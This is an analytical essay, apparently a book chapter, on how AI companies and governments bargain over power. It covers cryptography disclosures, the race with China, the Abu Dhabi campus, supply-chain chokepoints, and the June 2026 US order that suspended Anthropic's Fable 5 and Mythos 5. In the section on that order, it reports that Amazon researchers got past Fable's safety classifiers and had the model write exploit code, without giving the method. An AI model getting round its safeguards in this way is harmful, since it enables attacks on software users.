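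The public learned of this gradually. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. Two days later the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while American agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies then tried to calm people with coordinated statements.

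In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. These differed from the attack announced on 30 November and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

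Reports conflict on whether AI firms paused their AI-powered cryptography research. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused it at the NSA's request, Google in November and Anthropic since October, according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026). The joint statement announced no pause, and the news agency AFP took it to mean that tests were continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

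The AI companies knew about the weaknesses first, unless the NSA had already found them in secret, which outsiders can't determine. But government specialists could assess a discovery once they knew of it. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called one "new" and "valid", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Everyone else had to trust the companies and the specialists, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to rely on "whisper networks" to make security decisions.

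The companies' knowledge did not let them dictate terms. If Reuters is right, they stopped valuable research because an agency asked them to. The NSA is now considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. A first-look rule would entitle it to information that the companies have so far volunteered, but it would still depend on them to recognise and report findings.

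### The race with China

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Intelligence officials, by contrast, used foreign competition as a reason to pause, because they feared that China might steal the work.

OpenAI made a similar argument about copyright in March 2025, when it told the White House that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lacked the right to use copyrighted works. This framed a dispute between AI companies and publishers as a question of national security, on which publishers have much less to offer.

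The race frame can support opposing policies and favour different companies. Anthropic argues that chip exports would help China catch up, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that selling to China keeps the world's developers building on American technology. Both want the United States to win but draw opposite conclusions about Nvidia's sales. Agreement on the frame still matters because it rules out other questions, such as whether a country should build these models at all.

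People from the industry helped shape the American version of this frame. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, and its members included executives from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2021 the commission warned that America was unprepared to compete with China in AI and urged much more public spending. But its vice-chair was a former deputy defence secretary, and defence officials had worried about Chinese technology for years, so the companies gave officials arguments and examples for a belief that many already held.

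*Silicon Sovereigns* calls the arms race a "comfortingly familiar frame" and argues that the more important divide may be between public and private power. Its account of regulation supports this, since states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. That fear benefits companies even when they don't mention competition with China.

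### The call to slow down

Many people in the industry have also argued that AI is moving too fast. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories sought the means to slow down later, so signing did not commit their employers to slow down now.

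Amodei called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company backed the call, but Huang and Trump rejected it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

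David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In the classic version of this charge, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. If the assessments and testing cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A law limited to frontier developers would exempt the start-up until it tried to develop frontier models itself.

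Defenders of the plan reply that the companies are asking for limits on themselves. The waiting period is the best evidence, because Anthropic profits from using its newest models to build their successors, and the waiting period would restrict that. The leading companies would also lose the most from it. The best open-weight model, which is Chinese, is only about three months behind the best closed models. If Chinese developers did not wait, a delay of up to 90 days could use up much of that lead, though a delay in research might not delay a release by as long.

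Anthropic's conduct does not settle the matter. When Amodei asked the industry to slow down, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. He may want everyone to slow down but see no point in doing it alone, or the call may have carried no risk for him because he expected no law. Anthropic's response to a bill that Congress might pass would be a better test, especially if the bill included the waiting period and Anthropic still lobbied for it.

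The September call to slow down has so far had less effect on Washington than the race with China. VandeHei and Allen report that Trump has no interest in new regulations and has endorsed a framework in which companies regulate themselves. If the largest developers could decide which problem the government addresses, the call should have had more effect. It succeeded only on requests that companies could meet without a law, such as admitting evaluators of their own choosing.

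### Whether debate about AI serves the industry

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) take the suspicion of capture much further, arguing that public debate about AI, including criticism of it, contains "decoys" that draw attention away from who is gaining money, infrastructure and influence. Debate about whether AI is an existential danger, for example, treats the technology as immensely powerful and its makers as the people best placed to control it. Criticism of biased outputs encourages the company to improve its product. Meanwhile, investors, chip companies and cloud providers continue to make deals. Well-meaning critics can create decoys without intending to deceive anyone.

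Their example of a regulatory decoy is Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for an agency to license AI developers. Altman later went along with Trump's order removing barriers to AI, which they take as a sign that he valued a place in policymaking more than any particular rule. The scope of AI evaluations also fits their account, since evaluators examine models, training runs and safety practices, but not Anthropic's $895.4 billion in computing commitments or its founders' voting rights.

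Other evidence counts against the idea that such debate protects the industry. The local votes in November to restrict data centres concerned infrastructure that debate about AI supposedly hides. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that month, citing the Hugging Face break-in and 79 other incidents as signs of a "loss of control". OpenAI can hardly have wanted a debate about safety to lead to a lawsuit.

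Vertesi and colleagues expect the industry to absorb many of its challengers, so they could answer that it will adapt. But if the industry benefits from both successful and unsuccessful criticism, no outcome could prove them wrong. Their narrower claim, that rules about models do not change who owns compute, is easier to test and fits most of the American proposals. They also praise the European Union's Digital Markets Act for regulating the largest technology companies as "gatekeepers" instead of judging individual products. That law followed years of public argument about the companies' power, so debate can address the arrangements that they say it hides.

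## Firms as actors across borders

Most of the companies that the European Union has designated as gatekeepers under its Digital Markets Act are American, so a dispute over the law can involve the European Commission, the company and the US government. Until the 1970s, most scholars of international relations would have studied only the governments in such a dispute. They regarded companies, like geography, as part of the setting in which diplomats and soldiers worked.

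### Do companies count?

Nye and Keohane (1971), in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, argued that the state-centric view of world politics left out too much. They studied transnational relations, meaning regular dealings across borders in which at least one party is not a government or an intergovernmental body. They also counted a foreign subsidiary's business within its host country, but not a company's dealings at home. By this definition, OpenAI engages in transnational relations when it negotiates in Abu Dhabi but not when it lobbies Congress.

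Nye and Keohane still considered states the most important actors. They thought it misleading to speak of governments losing control, because governments had rarely controlled events abroad for long. But governments had become more ambitious. Before 1914, few tried to plan economic growth or secure full employment, so they had less reason to care where private money went.

Nye and Keohane listed five effects of transnational relations on governments. Contact with foreigners changes people's attitudes, and interest groups in different countries join forces. States come to depend on foreign companies, which makes some policies too damaging to pursue. Governments at the centre of a network gain influence over other governments. In the mid-1960s, for instance, the United States tried to slow France's nuclear programme by forbidding IBM's French subsidiary to sell certain computers to the French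 government. Large organisations also pursue their own foreign policies, as oil companies did when they worsened Britain's quarrel with Iran in the early 1950s.

Robert Gilpin, who contributed *The Politics of Transnational Economic Relations* to the same collection, argued in *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975) that American firms spread abroad after the Second World War because American power made it safe and profitable. American troops protected Western Europe, the dollar was the world's main currency, and the US government tolerated European tariffs as long as American firms could build factories behind them. Gilpin expected the firms to lose much of their freedom if American power declined.

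Samuel Huntington's *Transnational Organizations in World Politics* (1973) grouped copper companies with intelligence agencies and churches because all were large, centrally directed bureaucracies that did a specialised job in many countries. They needed access to territory, which only governments could grant. As more organisations sought access, governments could demand more in return. Huntington therefore thought that the spread of multinational companies could strengthen states, including poor ones.

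Thomas Risse-Kappen, who edited *Bringing Transnational Relations Back In* (1995), asked why transnational organisations succeed in some countries and fail in others. In his account, an outsider must reach the officials who matter and then gather enough support to change a policy. Outsiders struggle to get a hearing in a centralised state, but policy can change a great deal once the leaders agree. In a fragmented state, they can easily find a sympathetic official but have trouble building a winning coalition. He also thought that outsiders gained access more easily where international agreements already covered the subject.

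A small invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose that each official agrees with a developer half the time, independently of the others. With one decision-maker, the developer has a 50% chance of finding an ally and the same chance of winning. With four, each of whom can block the policy, the chances are:

At least one agrees: 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

All four agree: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

Few real policies need everyone's consent, so the second figure exaggerates the difficulty.

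### Triangular diplomacy

*Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991) draws on studies of Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya to describe a three-sided diplomacy in which states bargain with states, states with firms, and firms with firms. In the opening chapter, "The New Diplomacy", Stopford and Strange explain that this arose because states had come to compete less for territory than for the means to create wealth within their own territory, and firms controlled many of those means.

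A trade dispute between two governments can hurt a firm in an unrelated industry. In *The growing interdependence between transnational corporations and Governments*, Stopford gave the example of Britain's decision to cut its import quota for Indonesian T-shirts. Indonesia retaliated by stopping work on a chemical plant that a British firm was building. The dispute was over less than £5 million of annual trade but put £100 million of assets at risk, and a plant builder would have had little reason to follow the textile trade.

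Strange urged scholars of international relations to study these bargains. More than 25 years later, Babic, Fichtner and Heemskerk concluded in *States versus Corporations* (2017) that most of them had ignored the advice or followed it poorly.

### The data centres in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates' largest AI project involves all three kinds of bargaining. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a 26-square-kilometre data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return it would get Nvidia's chips and other American technology.

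The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. The Emirati company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and the first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that everything after this phase is still only planned.

The companies remained subject to American export controls after the agreement between the governments. The Commerce Department first approved chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, under conditions that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called "very strict". In November 2025 it approved the sale to G42 itself of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, if the company met security and reporting requirements (NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*).

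In July 2026 the department relaxed the rules, citing the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, according to Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026). Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right for only 270 days, until 6 April 2027 according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval, on which the Commerce Department consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

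In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati company, on the condition that G42 end its relationship with the Chinese company Huawei (Silicon UK's *US Revokes Biden-Era AI Export Rule*). This private contract secured something the US government wanted a year before the US and the UAE announced their own deal. In November 2026 OpenAI, G42 and the UAE's state oil company, ADNOC, announced a partnership to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production (UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

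G42 is hard to place on the triangle because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A company that negotiates with G42 is therefore also negotiating with the state. American officials had to settle the same ambiguity when they wrote the July rule, and they excluded state-owned corporations from the exemption for government agencies and listed G42 as a commercial company.

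The table shows what each party could withhold.

| Party | What it could withhold | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Chip approvals, including G42's after April 2027 | Without G42's approval, chips could still go to OpenAI or Oracle on the campus if no unapproved company used them |
| UAE government and G42 | Land, electricity and money | Construction would stop, but the UAE would put its supply of chips at risk |
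| OpenAI | Its models and its use of the site | G42 would need another large customer, such as Microsoft |
| Nvidia | Chips | G42 would need another designer's chips, probably under the same American controls |

Washington has the strongest veto because no other party can replace its approval, and it keeps that veto after the UAE has spent its money. Under the obsolescing bargain, a host government gains the stronger bargaining position once the buildings are standing, but here the home state can reopen the terms when its approval expires. The UAE has also weakened its own position by promising not to look elsewhere. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May 2026 that the country was "not hedging", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). That may have reassured American officials, but it made any threat to buy Chinese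 technology less believable.

Iran, which was not part of the bargain, has also changed the project. In March 2026 its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Amazon, like the British plant builder in Indonesia, was harmed by a conflict between governments. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan for the campus, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. The National notes that each extra site needs its own grid connection, and that splitting the chips between sites can slow the training of large models.

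### Centralised and fragmented states

Risse-Kappen compared centralised and fragmented states directly. The other predictions in this table extend the cited arguments to a frontier developer that wants to enter each kind of state.

| Theory | Centralised state | Fragmented state |
|---|---|---|
| Gilpin | The developer gets in if its home state has power or an alliance there | The same |
| Huntington | One government can charge a high price for access | Regions that compete for the developer may lower the price |
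| Risse-Kappen | Access is hard, but the developer may then have a large effect | Access is easy, but changing national policy is hard |
| Stopford and Strange | A few leaders can settle a deal quickly | The developer must make several bargains, which may conflict |

The UAE is a good test of the first column. Access ran through a few people close to the ruling family, and construction was fast once they agreed. An executive of the data-centre company Khazna told Khaleej Times that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed within about a year of the announcement (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). The National attributes the speed to state-backed bodies that plan electricity generation, transmission and much of the demand together. In the United States, by contrast, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections.

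This fits what Stopford and Strange's argument implies about speed. It supports Risse-Kappen less clearly, because OpenAI may not have changed Emirati policy much. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, long before it had a deal with OpenAI, so the company was offering something the leadership already wanted.

Huntington's argument fits this case less well. The UAE paid a great deal to attract the project and has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, though not all of that is for AI. Many countries can offer land, but few companies can supply the best chips, and Washington controls their export. The UAE may be able to demand more as electricity gets scarcer elsewhere. But supplying electricity is costly for the UAE too, since the project's first gigawatt at full load would use almost three times as much as all the country's data centres do today.

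Gilpin's argument fits best. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and the United States eased its chip rules partly in return for military support. Iran attacked the Gulf states that hosted American forces, a drawback of American protection that Gilpin's account of post-war Europe did not emphasise.

The United States is the obvious fragmented state for the second column, but its own developers are domestic firms there, so the Chinese developer DeepSeek is a better test. Within a week of releasing its R1 model in January 2025, DeepSeek had the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Texas, New York and Virginia soon barred the app from state government devices, but other Americans could still use it. DeepSeek gained access as easily as Risse-Kappen would expect, though for a product rather than a lobbyist. Access was easier than Gilpin would expect,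 since China had neither power over the United States nor an alliance with it that could have opened the market.

G42's pursuit of American chips is a better test of political influence, although G42 isn't a frontier developer. It had several routes into American politics. Microsoft had invested in it, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had criticized a Biden administration rule that limited chip exports to many countries. The Trump administration revoked that rule in May 2025. G42's opponents, including the House committee on China and some officials within the administration, feared that the chips would help Beijing. G42 won its first direct approval about 19 months after Microsoft's investment, and its current approval is temporary. This resembles Risse-Kappen's fragmented state, in which an outsider finds allies easily but struggles to win outright.

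However, the Commerce Department could approve the chips without a vote in Congress, and the deal moved forward after the president backed it. Policymaking in the United States is fragmented for AI legislation but much more centralised for export licensing. A theory that assigns each country a single type will therefore miss differences between policy areas. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of institutions, because the two countries differ in size, wealth and military power.

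### When states and companies gain together

Every side in a triangular bargain may gain power. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue against the view that a company's gain in power must be the state's loss. They define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable the other, and sort their cases by who acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other.

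| Who acts | Effect | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Weakens states | Russian operatives used Meta's Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election; Meta's platforms also carried dissent in Russia, which banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022 |
| State | Weakens companies | The European Union requires audits and can fine the largest online platforms up to 6% of annual turnover |
| Company | Strengthens a state | DeepSeek censors its answers as Chinese rules require, and government services use its models |
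| State | Strengthens companies | The Trump administration repealed Biden's AI safety order and promoted Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion |

The election case is the least convincing, because the Russian government used Meta's platform to influence the United States. Nye and Keohane would have classed this as one government gaining influence over another. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they cannot always tell whether a company intends to weaken a state or only gives others the means to do so. They also do not measure how much power anyone gained or lost, or follow what each side does next.

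In the last case, a foreign state also helped to strengthen an American company, because Stargate's money came mainly from private investors and from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The UAE benefits in turn if OpenAI's models make its oil company and ministries more capable. Each side now has more to lose from a break, so each has more influence over the other. Huawei lost a customer, which is easy to overlook in a framework that covers one state and one company at a time.

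These theories mostly treat a company as a single actor, but its employees may disagree with it. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, treats AI researchers and engineers as political actors too. In 2018 Google's employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Reis thinks pressure from employees matters more because governments have strong reasons to rely on powerful companies instead of restraining them. She also cites evidence that employees have resisted military work less in recent years.

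### Selling a model without a local presence

Unlike a copper company, which has to go where the copper is, an AI developer can run its model in one country and sell its output in many others. Nye and Keohane's definition covers this, since they noted that bankers could already move vast sums abroad without leaving their offices. Huntington's argument fits this case badly because the developer may need no land, factory or workers in the customer's country.

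A government can still control access to its market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. Although OpenAI had no office in the European Union that Italy could threaten to close, it blocked Italian users and then negotiated. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, giving more information about its use of data, and letting people object to their data being used in training. Italy may have had more influence than its market alone would suggest, because European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT during those weeks.

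Blocking a service also deprives a country's own people of it. A government that refuses a mine gives up royalties, but one that blocks an AI model may disrupt hospitals, companies and its own ministries. The harm is greatest when the state depends on the service in an emergency. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that Ukraine relied on Elon Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, in 2022 and 2023 without knowing for certain who decided how it could use it.

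Huntington's theory therefore works better for countries that host data centres than for countries that only use the models. Al Otaiba has claimed that the Abu Dhabi campus could serve roughly half the world's population. If it does, the UAE can bargain over the land and electricity that the developer needs. Kenya, whose bargains with foreign manufacturers Stopford and Strange studied, would have no such site to offer a developer that served Nairobi from Abu Dhabi, but it could still tax, restrict or refuse to buy the service.

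Governments have also begun to regulate remote use directly. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, even if those companies import no chips themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the test depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

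These controls are much weaker against open-weight models. Texas could keep DeepSeek's app off official phones, but DeepSeek had published R1's trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers could run the model without dealing with the company. Once people have copied a model, their government has no foreign company to negotiate with over its use.

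## How home states use their control over AI firms

A host state can keep a foreign AI company out of its own market, but the company's home state can order it to cut off customers in every other country. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why only a few governments have this kind of power. It defines the term as a state's use of its jurisdiction over a network's central points to cut others off or watch them.

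### Why networks have centres

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or data centres, and the ties between them. Ties tend to gather around a few nodes, partly because this is cheaper. Connecting 100 banks directly to one another takes 4,950 lines, but connecting each of them to a central exchange takes only 100. A service also becomes more useful as more people join it, and the operators of the busiest nodes learn the most from their traffic. Once nearly everyone uses the same centre, leaving it makes sense only if others leave too.

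Companies build these centres to save or make money, and governments work out later how to use them. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. The subpoena was much harder to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, and the Treasury used the records to trace terrorists' money. Farrell and Newman call this kind of surveillance the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

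"Weaponized Interdependence" calls the power to cut others off the chokepoint effect. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iran's banks. Getting them reconnected became one of Iran's main aims in the talks over its nuclear programme. In Hirschman's account, Germany could put pressure on Bulgaria because the two countries traded heavily. The United States hardly traded with Iran, so closing its own market would have done little. Instead, it hurt Iran by getting its banks cut off from a company that Iran's other trading partners used.

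A state needs jurisdiction over the central companies, and laws and agencies that let it give them orders. Farrell and Newman thought the United States had both in finance, as long as Europe cooperated. Online, American companies carried much of the world's traffic, and American intelligence agencies could demand data from them. But Washington had promoted an open internet for decades and had few legal means of making a company drop a whole country's users. Farrell and Newman therefore expected it to use its technology companies to watch people, but not to cut countries off.

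### Chokepoints in the AI supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares how concentrated the layers of the AI supply chain are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market that scores above 1,800 highly concentrated. The last column of the table adds the states with jurisdiction over the leading suppliers.

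| Layer | Index | Main jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | About 1,150 | United States, China |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | China |
| Gallium production | About 9,800 | China |
| Leading-edge lithography (printing chip patterns) | 10,000 | Netherlands |

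Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest for models and cloud services and severe for physical inputs. That is right for a competition authority, but it understates what a government can control. The index for cloud services counts Amazon, Google and Microsoft separately, although the US government can give orders to all three. Together they hold around 65% of the public cloud market, so counting them as one American supplier would give cloud services a score of at least 65², or 4,225, three times the published figure.

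The most concentrated physical inputs come from outside the United States, but Washington has found ways to control some of them. In 2020 it required chipmakers anywhere in the world to get a licence before using American equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Washington needed the Dutch government's cooperation to restrict lithography machines, and the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced ones to China.

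China has chokepoints too. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and magnets made from them, and some foreign car factories ran short. That July the United States dropped its new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China, as part of a deal that also covered rare earths. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing the supply, because a higher price does little harm. If magnets make up 1% of a product's cost, doubling their price raises that cost by only 1%, but a factory with no magnets has to stop. Akimitsu also found that mineral reserves are spread across more countries than refining is. China's hold over these minerals therefore comes from refineries, which other countries could build.

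The American rule on renting computing power to Chinese-owned companies, which took effect in November 2026, lets Washington block access to computing power and monitor who rents it. It applies above the capacity of roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on a large Chinese-owned customer. If a data centre refuses to describe its checks, the Commerce Department will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). American officials could therefore learn who rents large amounts of computing power in a country such as Malaysia without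 any agreement with its government.

A home state can also gain information about foreign users of its firms' models. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. A foreign ministry that uses the model therefore leaves a month of its requests with an American company, and an American court or agency might demand them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit advanced models for government testing 30 days before release. It explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order that cut off Anthropic's newest models came ten days later.

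On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and block those that look like hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its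 own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to companies that sell chip equipment to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

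Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence services might use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

The legal grounds were open to challenge. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely, without handing over the technology or source code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators think it has none. The regulation on military intelligence also names particular countries, while the order covered Canadians and Germans too. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its fear of foreign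 intelligence services.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet build perfect safeguards, so the same standard would halt almost every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. The company later found that all eight models it tested, some much weaker than Fable, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the order.

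Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei stayed out of the detailed talks, which reduced friction. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

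Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company did and promised:

- A new classifier blocks the technique that Amazon found in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.
- Government evaluators will get early access to models that push forward capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious bypasses and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
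- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

It was unclear at the time which of these had persuaded officials to lift the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

### Effects abroad and the limits that remained

The European Union lost its promised access to Mythos within days of Anthropic's offer. Before the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the order as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. Governments at the summit discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would deepen other countries' fear of a cybersecurity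 gap between those with access and those without.

From 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply either model abroad. But it said it was still coordinating with the government on which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, and the EU's cybersecurity agency waited until September for access.

According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), Anthropic also withheld the newer Mythos 5.1 from that agency and from Britain's AI Security Institute, which it had never before left out of pre-release testing. Anthropic did not explain why. It may have acted on a request from Washington, guessed what Washington wanted, or had reasons of its own. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. An informal limit is harder to challenge than a licence requirement because there is no official decision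 to appeal.

### Who had power over whom

The strongest evidence for the state's dominance is how quickly Anthropic obeyed an order that it publicly called wrong. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, considers it settled that governments, not companies, will decide which models or uses are too dangerous. OpenAI's behaviour supports this. At the administration's request, without a public order, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

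Anthropic fought the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation in court, and a judge suspended it within weeks, but the company did not sue over the export order. Export decisions are harder for a company to challenge, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of government agencies. Violations can also be crimes. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue, partly because it had employees in Canada. Lutnick's withdrawal of the order removed the most pressing reason for a judge to rule on it.

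However, the order was an easy test of the state's power. Few customers could have come to depend on Fable in its first three days, and they could go back to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. An order against every Claude model would have disrupted far more American companies and done the administration much more harm. Washington's ability to stop a new model doesn't prove that it could bear the consequences of stopping one the economy relied on.

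The order did harm some of the government's own interests. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to a report that GovConWire cites. Officials also want other countries to build on American AI, and the order gave those countries a reason not to. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the risk of another shutdown could have hindered the sale.

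Both sides therefore had reasons to settle quickly, as the mutual dependence view predicts. But the settlement was lopsided, because the government restored access it had taken away, while Anthropic offered testing, information, staff and computing power. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, so Anthropic may have conceded less than the list suggests.

The withdrawal of the order is weak evidence that Anthropic had power over the government, because officials may have got what they wanted. They had told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, and they did so after it added the classifier. The evidence would be stronger if they had lifted the order while they were still worried. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the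 testers thought this of the old safeguards, the order may have been a mistake, and officials may have withdrawn it for that reason rather than because Anthropic pressured them.

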